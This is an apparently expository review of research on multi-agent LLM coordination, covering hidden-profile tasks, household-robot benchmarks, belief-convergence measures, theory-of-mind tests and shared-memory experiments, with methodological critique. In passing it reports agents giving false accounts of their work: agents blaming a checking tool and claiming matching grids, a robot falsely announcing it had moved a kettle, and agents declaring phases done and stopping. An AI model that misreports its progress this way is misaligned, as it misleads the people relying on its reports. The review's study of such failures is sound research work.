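Hernandez and Wilson used GPT-4o to list the errors in each conversation, then grouped the errors into six types. Failure to use feedback differed most in frequency between outcomes, appearing in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. In one case of a related error, failure to verify progress, a checking tool reported that a difference remained on the grid, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. Unsuccessful conversations always ran to the 30-turn limit, so they had more opportunity for most kinds of error. Adding instructions aimed at all six types raised overall success from 60.5% to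 70.5%. This is better evidence than the error frequencies that some of the failures were avoidable, but it doesn't show which instruction helped.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the conditions under which agents do the same task. In one of its four tasks, a guide whose map shows a route directs a follower who has to draw that route. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the guide could see the drawing as it progressed. (One passage in the paper describes letting the guide see the drawing as the ordinary condition, but the analysis treats it as the added one.) The result resembles Clark and Krych's finding with Lego models, where directors adjusted their instructions to what they saw the builder doing.

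With the same basic prompt, visibility also raised accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.23 for Qwen3.6.

After every action, Chen and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were that they shared an understanding of the task. Their answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. In an investment game, agents could put money into a shared fund or keep it. Among agents given extra instructions about maintaining common ground, Qwen3.6 chose the shared fund 57% of the time in groups of three and never in groups of nine, while its average confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.91. The other three models also cooperated less in the larger groups, yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported more confidence and Llama 4 Maverick reported the same.

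### Hidden profiles

Unlike agents in a maze, who can see the question marks on their maps, agents in a hidden-profile test don't know what information they are missing. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. Each person receives a private fact and a set of shared facts that favours a wrong choice. The best choice becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts.

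Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 of these problems. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels and supplies and lies across a bridge. East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies through a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. The private facts are these:

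- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which looked like the worst option. No single private fact settles much, so an agent can easily think its own isn't worth mentioning.

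Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. A model's performance as a single agent did not reliably predict its performance in a group.

People also find these problems hard. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% afterwards, and 73.3% when given all the facts. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the pre-discussion and all-facts scores for people, and just under a third of it for GPT-4.1.

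The problems are difficult partly because nobody told the agents that their information differed. An agent that assumes everyone received the same briefing has little reason to repeat it. But telling GPT-4.1 about the difference raised its accuracy on the three problems only to 36.7%, and telling it to share everything raised accuracy to 46.7%. Li and colleagues found that weaker models tended to agree on a popular option before the agents had shared their private facts.

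Agents can reason correctly and agree on an estimate without learning anything from each other. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If either connector is equally likely, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it has seen. The agents would learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they would learn whether the delivery matched the order by exchanging the names of the connectors.

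CollabSim tests newer models on a hidden-profile task, but its results are hard to interpret. Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%. All the scores are multiples of a third, which suggests that each is based on very few votes.

### Sending everything

Li and colleagues also had a program add everything each agent knew to its first message, so the agents no longer chose what to share. On 18 problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main obstacle had been getting the facts into the conversation.

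The same result shows that an agent can succeed at a split-information task by sending everything it sees, without considering what its partner knows, wants or has misunderstood. o3's opening message in the maze came close to this, and Sun and colleagues report that agents often "dump their views". This is frequently a sensible strategy, but it means a high score is weak evidence of theory of mind. Even in CooperBench, where agents write separate parts of a program, the final score alone isn't enough to rule out this strategy.

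Limiting message length can discourage agents from sending everything they know. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and told another which entry was needed. With 64 tokens for communication, Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for its entry first, and 74 when the first agent had to send what it could of the table without being asked. But a more compact code let the first agent fit a whole table of up to 64 entries into the same limit, and Qwen3.5-27B then answered every question correctly without the second agent having to ask first. A limit therefore forces agents to choose what to send only if it is too tight for a compressed version of everything.

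Complete messages also cause errors. When Qwen3.5-27B received an entire table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when allowed to reason at greater length. The three errors came from reading the table, not from either agent's understanding of the other.

Outside the laboratory, agents often cannot share all their information, because the constraints that lead developers to use several agents in the first place also rule it out (*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, 2026). Even then, an agent may be able to ask a short, well-chosen question without much of a model of its partner. In the table game, the agent that needs entry 40 asks for entry 40, whoever its partner is. In a more demanding task, the right message would depend on what the partner has already seen or wrongly believes.

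## Comparing what each agent has seen and been told

An experimenter has to know what an agent has already seen to judge whether a message suits it, and a simulator can record this. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) used such records in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* to test whether talking made two simulated household robots' knowledge of a house more similar.

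### Two robots in one house

The study uses PARTNR, a benchmark of household chores. One agent controls a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. Both can explore, open things and move objects, but only the humanoid can clean objects, fill them or switch them on. One instruction is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. The agents start in different rooms. The program keeps a separate record of the rooms, furniture and objects each agent has come across, and neither agent ever sees the other's.

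In the silent condition, the agents could not exchange messages. In some of the other conditions, an agent that sent a message could not act that turn. In the rest, it could attach a message to any action. The researchers also varied the prompt, which told the agents either to write only when necessary or to write more often. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all five resulting conditions. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in the silent condition and with the prompt that discouraged unnecessary messages. All three models date from 2024.

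### Seen sets and belief sets

An agent's seen set contains everything it has observed. Its belief set contains all of that plus everything its partner has mentioned to it. Suppose agent 0 has seen a, b, c and d, and agent 1 has seen c, d and e. Agent 0 then sends a message that mentions a, c and x, but x does not exist. Agent 1's belief set is now a, c, d, e and x, while agent 0's is still a, b, c and d. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define five measures:

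| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation convergence | things both agents have seen ÷ things at least one has seen | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Belief convergence | things in both belief sets ÷ things in at least one | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Alignment gap | belief convergence − observation convergence | +0.10 |
| Information novelty | mentioned things that only the sender has seen ÷ all mentioned things | 1/3 |
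| Belief-sensitive messaging | share of mentioned things that only the sender has seen − share of the sender's seen set that is new to the receiver | 1/3 − 2/4 ≈ −0.17 |

Mentioning a brings the two belief sets closer together, and mentioning x pushes them apart. Without x, belief convergence would be 3/5, or 0.60.

Belief-sensitive messaging compares what the sender chose to mention with a random choice. Half of what agent 0 has seen is new to agent 1, so random mentions would be new half of the time. Only one of agent 0's three mentions was new, so its score is negative. The invented object x causes this too, because the score would be exactly 0 without it. A negative score can reflect ordinary grounding rather than a fault, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür accept. An agent that proposes a plan will often need to mention objects that both partners know.

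### Less conflict and less success

Conflict, in this study, means that both agents choose the same action on the same target at a step where both are planning. Success means that the pair completed every part of the task. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Condition | Success | Conflict | Messages per episode | Observation convergence | Belief convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
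| Silent | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Costed messages, used sparingly | 0.529 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Costed messages, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.000 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Free messages, used sparingly | 0.412 | 0.224 | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.014 | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Talking nearly eliminated conflict, but the pairs finished fewer tasks. Success was even lower when messages did not use up turns, so lost turns do not fully explain the drop. When messages did use up turns, success also fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large.

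The size of the sample is unclear. The stated number is 80 episodes, but 80 episodes cannot produce a success rate of 0.706, because 56 successes would give 0.700 and 57 would give 0.713. The only number up to 100 that fits all five rates is 51, with 36 successes in silence and 27 with sparing, costed messages. The main result would then depend on a difference of nine episodes. Mistral Large's drop is at most five episodes in 100, which is too few to be significant at the level the paper reports (p < 0.01). (The step limit is also uncertain. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give 2,000 steps on a conference poster and 10,000 in the paper, where one example episode runs for 6,869.)

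The fall in conflict is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. If one agent uses its turn to send a message while the other moves, they have chosen different actions, so the step can't count as a conflict. The measure also ignores steps when only one agent is planning. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), who ran the same benchmark in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, note that the two agents rarely plan at the same step because their actions take different amounts of time. This may explain how silent pairs finished most of their tasks despite a conflict rate of 94%.

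The dialogues show some of what went wrong. In one episode with free messages, the agents first had to move an electric kettle to the entryway. The robot immediately and falsely announced that it had done so, while the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle. A moment later, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in place, and the robot wrote that it was still looking for it. The humanoid corrected the robot, which replied "Got it". As with the two Grok 3 agents in the maze, an agent had evidence of a mistake and disregarded it when its partner disagreed. This pair completed none of the task, whereas the silent pair had completed 83% of it.

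In other episodes, one agent declared a phase finished, the other confirmed it, and both stopped working.

### Things neither agent had seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the failures to the content of the messages. Between 60% and 69% of mentions referred to things that neither agent had seen. When they excluded these mentions, the alignment gap changed from negative to positive in every condition where the agents talked. In the condition where messages carried a penalty and agents sent them sparingly, it rose from −0.15 to +0.19. They conclude that accurate dialogue aligns the agents' beliefs and that hallucinated references cancel the gain.

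The change of sign follows from the definitions. Once things that neither agent has seen are removed, a mention changes the receiver's belief set only if the sender alone has seen the item. The receiver then gains an item that the sender already has, which raises convergence. The corrected gap therefore can't be negative, whatever the agents write, so only its size is informative.

"Hallucinated" is also too strong a word for all of these mentions. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür put invented objects in the same category as objects that an agent names from its instructions before anyone has found them. Their example of a successful dialogue includes some mentions in this category. When the robot reports that the toy pineapple and the toy food are next to each other on a counter, the program classifies one of these three things as seen by neither agent. The pair completed the whole task, so that mention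 probably did little harm.

The count also depends on how the agents write. The program finds only exact identifiers, such as the label for a particular counter, and misses phrases like "the lamp". In a sample of 60 messages, the program found 63 mentions and GPT-4.1-mini found 206. Most of the extra mentions were also of things neither agent had seen, so a fuller count would raise the percentage, but it still wouldn't separate forecasts from inventions.

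### When a shared error counts as agreement

In the worked example, x enters only agent 1's belief set, but agent 0 brought it up and presumably believes in it too. If we add x to agent 0's set, the two sets share four of six items and belief convergence rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The agents are now wrong about the same thing, yet they score higher than they would if neither had heard of x.

This can also happen under the existing rules. If agent 1 replies that it will fetch x, the program adds x to agent 0's belief set because the reply mentions x, and convergence becomes 0.67. The same false belief lowers the score if the receiver silently accepts it but raises the score if the receiver repeats it. The program never removes anything from a belief set, so a message explaining that x does not exist would have the same effect as one promising to fetch it.

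*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) applies a stricter rule to people working on a joint task. A statement becomes common ground only when at least two of them accept it at the same time. Anyone who expresses doubt drops out of the group that shares the statement, and a denial removes it from the common ground. Adapting this rule for agents would keep an experimenter from assuming that an agent believes every message it receives. An error that both agents accept would still count as common ground, which is reasonable because partners can share a false assumption. Experimenters should therefore score agreement and accuracy separately.

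The sets also list things without their locations or states, so two agents who believe the kettle is in different rooms would count as agreeing fully about it. The false report in the kettle episode was about its location, so these measures could not have detected the misunderstanding even if the agents had used the kettle's exact identifier.

### Knowing the same things

The silent agents had the most similar knowledge, with an overlap of 0.92. Each had explored the house for itself, so they could know the same things without knowing that the others knew them too, like the children whose father tells each of them privately. Measuring shared understanding by belief convergence would rank these agents first, even though they kept choosing the same action on the same target.

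Some of the overlap between the silent agents' records may have come from the software. According to Szlatincsán and colleagues, who had to change PARTNR to give each agent its own view, the software by default lets the robot perceive whatever the simulated human perceives. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe their agents' records as private, but if any of this sharing remained, the silent agents' records would have overlapped more than their own exploration could explain.

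Szlatincsán and colleagues also tested sharing knowledge without talking. Whenever the two agents were in the same room, a program could merge what they knew about objects, accurately and at once. The study ran each configuration on 1,000 tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Sharing shortened episodes by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek and hardly changed their success rates. This supports the view that the content of the messages, not shared knowledge itself, caused the trouble in the talking conditions, although this test also used newer models.

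For Llama 3.1 8B, merging the agents' records lowered success from 60.9% to 54.3%. The merged record didn't show which agent had added what, so an object could appear in it without explanation. When the agents could also see what their partner was doing, success rose to 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the model couldn't connect the new information to its partner's activity. If they are right, the weakest model needed to know what its partner was doing before it could use the merged record, while the stronger models benefited from the record alone.

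Stronger models don't always infer that they share knowledge, either. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes games in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 received the same set of stories, while a third player, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. When the researchers told the first two models that they had the stories in common, the pair used the stories well. Without being told, neither showed much sign of inferring it, even though both could remember the previous three rounds.

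### Asking about the partner

Overlap between two records can't show whether agent 0 knows what agent 1 has seen. Asking agent 0 is the obvious way to find out, but many experimenters rely on behaviour alone. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper who could see the target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place, and where. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. The researchers counted correct puzzles, words, names for the pieces, and requests for clarification, but did not ask either partner what the other knew.

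Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's board. When the helper couldn't, pairs made more errors but asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings less often. Most of their messages expressed acceptance. At one point a person asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", and it replied that it couldn't see the board, then moved on to the next piece. Counting acceptances would have made these pairs seem to understand each other well. Asking both partners which piece was in the top left corner would have been a better test of shared understanding.

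In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions of this kind about 160 negotiations between agents from two unnamed model families. Each agent had a private table of how much it valued five issues, so the researchers knew the right answers. Given the transcript and its own table, a model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When asked what the partner believed about the agent's own priorities, the model matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents keep track of the conversation better than their partner's mind.

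A weakness of that comparison is that one model answered the questions for both sides. A "partner's belief" was the same model's reading of the same transcript, so the 72.5% may largely reflect how consistently the model reads a text. The model also did no better when prompted as one of the negotiators (51.2%) than as an outsider (53.8%). In Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, by contrast, people who took part in a conversation understood it better than people who overheard it.

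The researchers got their clearest result by changing only the reader's own table. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when the researchers had reversed them. So the model was sometimes answering as if the partner's priorities were the same as its own. Two copies of one model with similar instructions could answer many questions about each other correctly this way, without learning anything from their conversation.

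Asking agents how sure they are is less useful. When Chen and colleagues questioned agents, the agents' confidence was a poor guide to their behaviour, and it generally rose as a task went on. We would expect that rise whether or not the agents understood each other better.

Questions can also come from real failures. For *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) started with recorded runs that other researchers had labelled as misalignment between agents, using the MAST taxonomy of failures. They kept a run only if it showed what one agent knew or intended, how a second agent ignored this, and what the second agent should have done instead, and if there was a clear way to ask about it. In one run, an agent that handles Spotify needs an access token, but the agents keep exchanging passwords. The question is what the Spotify agent requires and what its supervisor should provide.

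Only 39 of the 242 examined runs met these conditions, and 28 of the 39 came from GPT-4o in a single system, MetaGPT. Many of the excluded runs involved repetitive loops or settings that conflicted with the task. So most of these failures, although labelled as misalignment, did not cleanly test whether one agent understood another. Also, the model that answers the questions is reading a transcript of the agents, so its score can't measure what those agents understood at the time.

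Ishfaq and Melo then used the questions to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the training barely changed the model. The trained and untrained versions gave identical answers to 28 test questions, and two of the answers passed. The scoring measured only how many words an answer shared, in order, with a reference answer, so even those two might be wrong about what the partner knew.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

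An agent may answer correctly and then ignore its own answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what a partner will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that partner. They measure the first by comparing predicted actions with actual ones. The second is the reward that the agent misses out on:

regret = best possible reward against this partner − reward the agent earned

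Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper has no regret, and one that chooses at random averages a regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B Chat correctly predicted 92.1% of its partner's moves, yet its regret was 0.86 per round, not much better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.12.

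Models that reason before answering can evidently also learn what works against a partner without being able to state a correct prediction of its moves. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against the same kind of partner, but predicted just 63.7% of the partner's moves.

Good adaptation in this game is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its partner. A simple program that learned which moves were rewarded had a regret of 0.08, and would have done as well against a slot machine with a fixed setting. Riemer and colleagues accept this, defining functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves without requiring it to have an explicit model of anyone. A test of shared understanding needs a harder case where the best action depends on what the partner knows.

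Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, built household tasks of this kind. The agents have private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send a limited number of messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when they had everyone's information, which works like a solo baseline. At the end of each run, a program checks whether the agents completed the task. It also asks each agent about another's knowledge, for example what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in. These are the average scores, as percentages, for the four models with complete runs:

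| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where models answered many questions correctly but no model completed any task in all three attempts. They conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. The results on the standard tasks fit that conclusion less well, because both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both.

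The selection of the hard tasks probably explains much of the difference. The researchers generated them from examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed. Choosing examples because models failed to complete the task, rather than because they answered questions about it incorrectly, tends to produce tasks in which agents know more than they achieve. The questions also seem to have been easier, since all these models answered more of them correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

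Timing also matters. In one failed run, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong one. If asked at the end of the run what its partners knew, the agent might still have answered correctly, but by then it was too late to help.

Asking agents earlier can change what they do. Szlatincsán and colleagues had agents predict their partner's next action each time they planned their own. The agents then mentioned their partner in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, but success fell by 2 to 7 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suspect that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Many of the correct predictions named what the partner was already doing. When a prediction had to match the partner's next action to count as correct, accuracy at predicting the type of action fell by more than a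 third.

An experimenter can avoid this interference by pausing a run and questioning a copy of the agent, which keeps the question and answer out of the original agent's input. If the copy knows what the partner is missing but the original then doesn't mention it, the original had the knowledge and failed to use it.

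## Coordination without conversation

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages when they share training or separately observe the same surroundings. Researchers can test how well agents coordinate this way by preventing them from messaging each other. The agents then cannot ask, confirm or correct anything, so any coordination must come from something other than grounding.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

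*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues developed for groups of people. In every round, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, every agent hears only that the total was "too high" or "too low". The agents don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

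An agent playing alone could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. If ten agents all do this, they name the same number every time, so their total is always a multiple of ten. If the target is 253, their total ends up alternating between 250 and 260. To win, they have to behave differently from each other. For example, seven could stay at 25 while three move to 26. Groups of people manage this by developing complementary roles.

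Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to start at the midpoint of the range and follow the feedback. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so Riedl looked for differences in the pattern of the guesses.

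### Information that only the group carries

The analysis relies on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. X carries one bit about the toss if learning X tells us the result, and none if the odds stay at fifty-fifty.

Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights only if the coins differ, a rule known as "exclusive or" (XOR). Seeing one coin doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is lit, because the other could still go either way, but seeing both lets us predict it with certainty. The coins therefore carry one bit of synergy about the lamp, which is information that several variables give together and none gives alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, contrast synergy with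 redundant information, which each of several variables carries, and unique information, which only one carries. They argue that a group's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

One of Riedl's tests compares the whole group with its parts. If V is the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, then:

score = I(V now; V next round) − the sum, over all agents, of I(that agent's guess now; V next round)

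I stands for mutual information. Suppose the lamp always keeps its present state for one more round. Its present state then carries one bit about its next state and each coin carries none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both people copied a single coin toss and the lamp followed that coin, the score would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten people copying, it would be −9. Riedl and Rosas warn that a negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it, which can hide real synergy.

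For each pair of agents, Riedl also estimated how much information about their next guesses came only from combining their current guesses. Another test measured how much the guesses of each set of three agents revealed about the group's next error.

### Two ways to shuffle a game

Riedl tested whether a score was meaningful by comparing it with scores from scrambled versions of the same game. Like the use of artificial pairs, scrambling keeps most of the material and removes one kind of connection.

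One shuffle removes the agents' identities by randomly reassigning the ten guesses among them within each round, so agent 3's guess might go to agent 8. The total stays the same, but no agent has a consistent history. If a score persists after this shuffle, it did not depend on who made which guess, so stable roles cannot be its source.

The other shuffle breaks the timing. It cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and puts the blocks in a random order. Guesses from the same round stay together, but most of the links between one round and the next disappear. A score that survives can't have depended much on agents reacting to earlier rounds, and may come from fixed habits, such as one agent always guessing high. (The main text of the paper describes this shuffle as preserving each agent's own pattern while disrupting the alignment between agents, which is a different operation from the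 one in its appendix.)

Neither shuffle controls for the feedback that all ten agents share. When the total is too high, they all have a reason to go lower, whether or not they are taking each other into account. Breaking the timing removes this common reaction along with any adaptation to one another, so a score higher than those of the shuffled games could come from either. To address this, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically halve the range and subtracted their expected behaviour.

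### The trouble with short games

Mutual information is hard to estimate from a few rounds. If two people each toss a coin ten times, some combinations will come up more often than others by chance, and the usual estimate will average a little under 0.1 bits even though the true value is zero. In the whole-minus-parts formula, ten such errors, one for each agent, lower the score by most of a bit. The test on pairs has the opposite problem, because gaps in its table of combinations can look like synergy. Even if guesses count only as high or low, the table has 16 combinations, and there are often only 10 or 15 rounds to fill it.

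The game also ends when the group wins, so the best groups leave the shortest records. Struggling groups have more time to develop elaborate patterns, which could make synergy look like a cause of failure.

Riedl reduced these problems by sorting guesses into just two categories, adding half an observation to every cell of the table, and subtracting the median score of the shuffled games. After this subtraction, a positive score shows that the real game scored higher than the median shuffled game, but the parts may still have added up to more than the whole. The largest corrected whole-minus-parts score was 4.9, but a group error with two categories can carry at most one bit, so the median score of that group's shuffled games must have been about −3.9 or lower.

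### What the groups did

The corrected whole-minus-parts scores were above zero in all three conditions, though the result was only just significant in the "think about others" condition (p=0.02). About 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the scores show at best a slight tendency across hundreds of groups. When Riedl cut every game off at ten rounds, only the "think about others" groups still passed when tested together (p=0.028).

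The test on pairs, by contrast, found significant synergy in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of "think about others" groups. When Riedl used three categories of guess instead of two, the result depended on which correction he applied. After he removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed the test and the "think about others" groups clearly failed (p=0.991). After he subtracted the behaviour of the simulated agents, only the "think about others" groups passed (p=0.025). He prefers the second correction because it removes what agents could achieve by following the feedback independently. That is sensible, but a result that reverses with the correction is weak evidence that the instruction to think about others made agents complement each other.

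The test on groups of three separated the conditions much more clearly. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error in the "think about others" condition (p=3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but not in the other conditions. However, adding the third agent's guess to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so this wasn't synergy among three agents. Riedl interprets it as agents converging on a common scheme. Individual agents also differed from one another most consistently in this condition, which is consistent with some having settled into roles.

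The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (β=0.24, p=0.014), though neither did alone. The coefficient means that each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. A natural reading is that a group needs its members to aim at the same thing and also to contribute different things. The evidence for this is modest. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and had to reweight the remaining groups to account for the roughly 23% that had finished by then. The study also did not randomly assign synergy to groups. The closest thing to a causal test estimated how much the "think about others" instruction raised success by raising synergy, and the result fell just short of significance (p=0.053).

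Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5% and 14% of its games, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B won between 51% and 75%. Three of the four models won fewer games with the instruction to think about others than with personas alone.

In their reasoning, some Qwen3 agents failed to consider that the other agents might have changed their guesses. They noted that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, concluded that this was impossible for whole numbers, and went back to the instructions. Others considered that the guesses might have changed, but couldn't work out how to respond and kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl had to add a line telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they were reconsidering it. With that line, groups of Qwen3 agents won more than half of their games.

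Riedl and Rosas later cited the original experiment as a confirmed case of emergence, but Riedl ran it, so their assessment isn't independent. In their guidelines for such claims, which are stricter than that description, they ask researchers to rule out shared experimental cues and caution that a high-order pattern in a group's behaviour doesn't imply a high-order mechanism behind it. The feedback in the guessing game is a shared cue, since every agent receives it in every round.

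### A store that nobody described as shared

The agents in the guessing game knew that they belonged to a group. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no reason to think other agents were present. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and access to a store where it could save values under names, or keys. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work, but all four agents shared it.

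Two of the agents each needed a number that the other had to compute. In one example, both had to report C_A times C_B. The first agent added up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, which was 34, and saved it. The second added up the digits of 659838 and saved the result, 39, as C_A. Each then listed the keys in the store, found the one it was missing, read the value and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

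The researchers ran nine models, usually in 50 "worlds" of four agents each. A second researcher then rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. In 215 of the original worlds, a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, and in 213 of those an agent then read another agent's entry. In the replication, this happened in 280 of 286 such worlds.

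GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 agents read each other's entries in all 50 of their original worlds, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in none of 100. Most of the difference between models came from whether the agents saved their own half of the calculation. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never did, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers placed the missing values in the store beforehand, the Gemini agents read them and both gave the right answer in all 50 worlds.

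In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied two things: whether the store was really shared, and whether the prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, in worlds out of 50, with the original laboratory first and the replication second:

| Store | Told to check again | An agent that needed a partner saved something | An agent read another's entry | Both partners answered correctly |
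|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | no | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | yes | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | no | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The agents never succeeded when the store was private, so their coordination depended on each other's entries. But they saved their results about as often when no other agent could read them, so they seem to have been keeping notes for themselves. A routine instruction about checking one's workspace, which doesn't mention a partner, accounted for nearly all the difference between perfect coordination and none.

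The reading agents may not have had a partner in mind either. The task named the values they needed, and 396 of the 615 reads in the original experiment used a key from the task text. An agent that needs C_A and sees an entry called C_A can read it without wondering who put it there. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of the 381 agents that needed a partner's value and read another agent's entry, and found that 21 mentioned another party. None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 agents did. In Clark and Marshall's terms, the two agents had a shared object, but neither had reason to believe that anyone else was present.

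Some of the apparent coordination was accidental. In an earlier stage of the replication, with different task wording, GPT-5-nano read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 worlds without listing the store. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent was looking for something it had saved itself, often under a key like "calc", that another agent had overwritten. No pair in those worlds answered correctly. An experimenter who counted only reads would have mistaken these collisions for coordination.

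### Focal points

The names in the task text let the two agents coordinate without arranging how. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. In the best-known example, two friends lose each other in New York and each has to guess where the other will go. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points usually depend on labels that already mean something to both people.

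Copies of one language model share a great deal of background, so we might expect them to choose the same focal points. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, with no effect on the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess and earn half a point.

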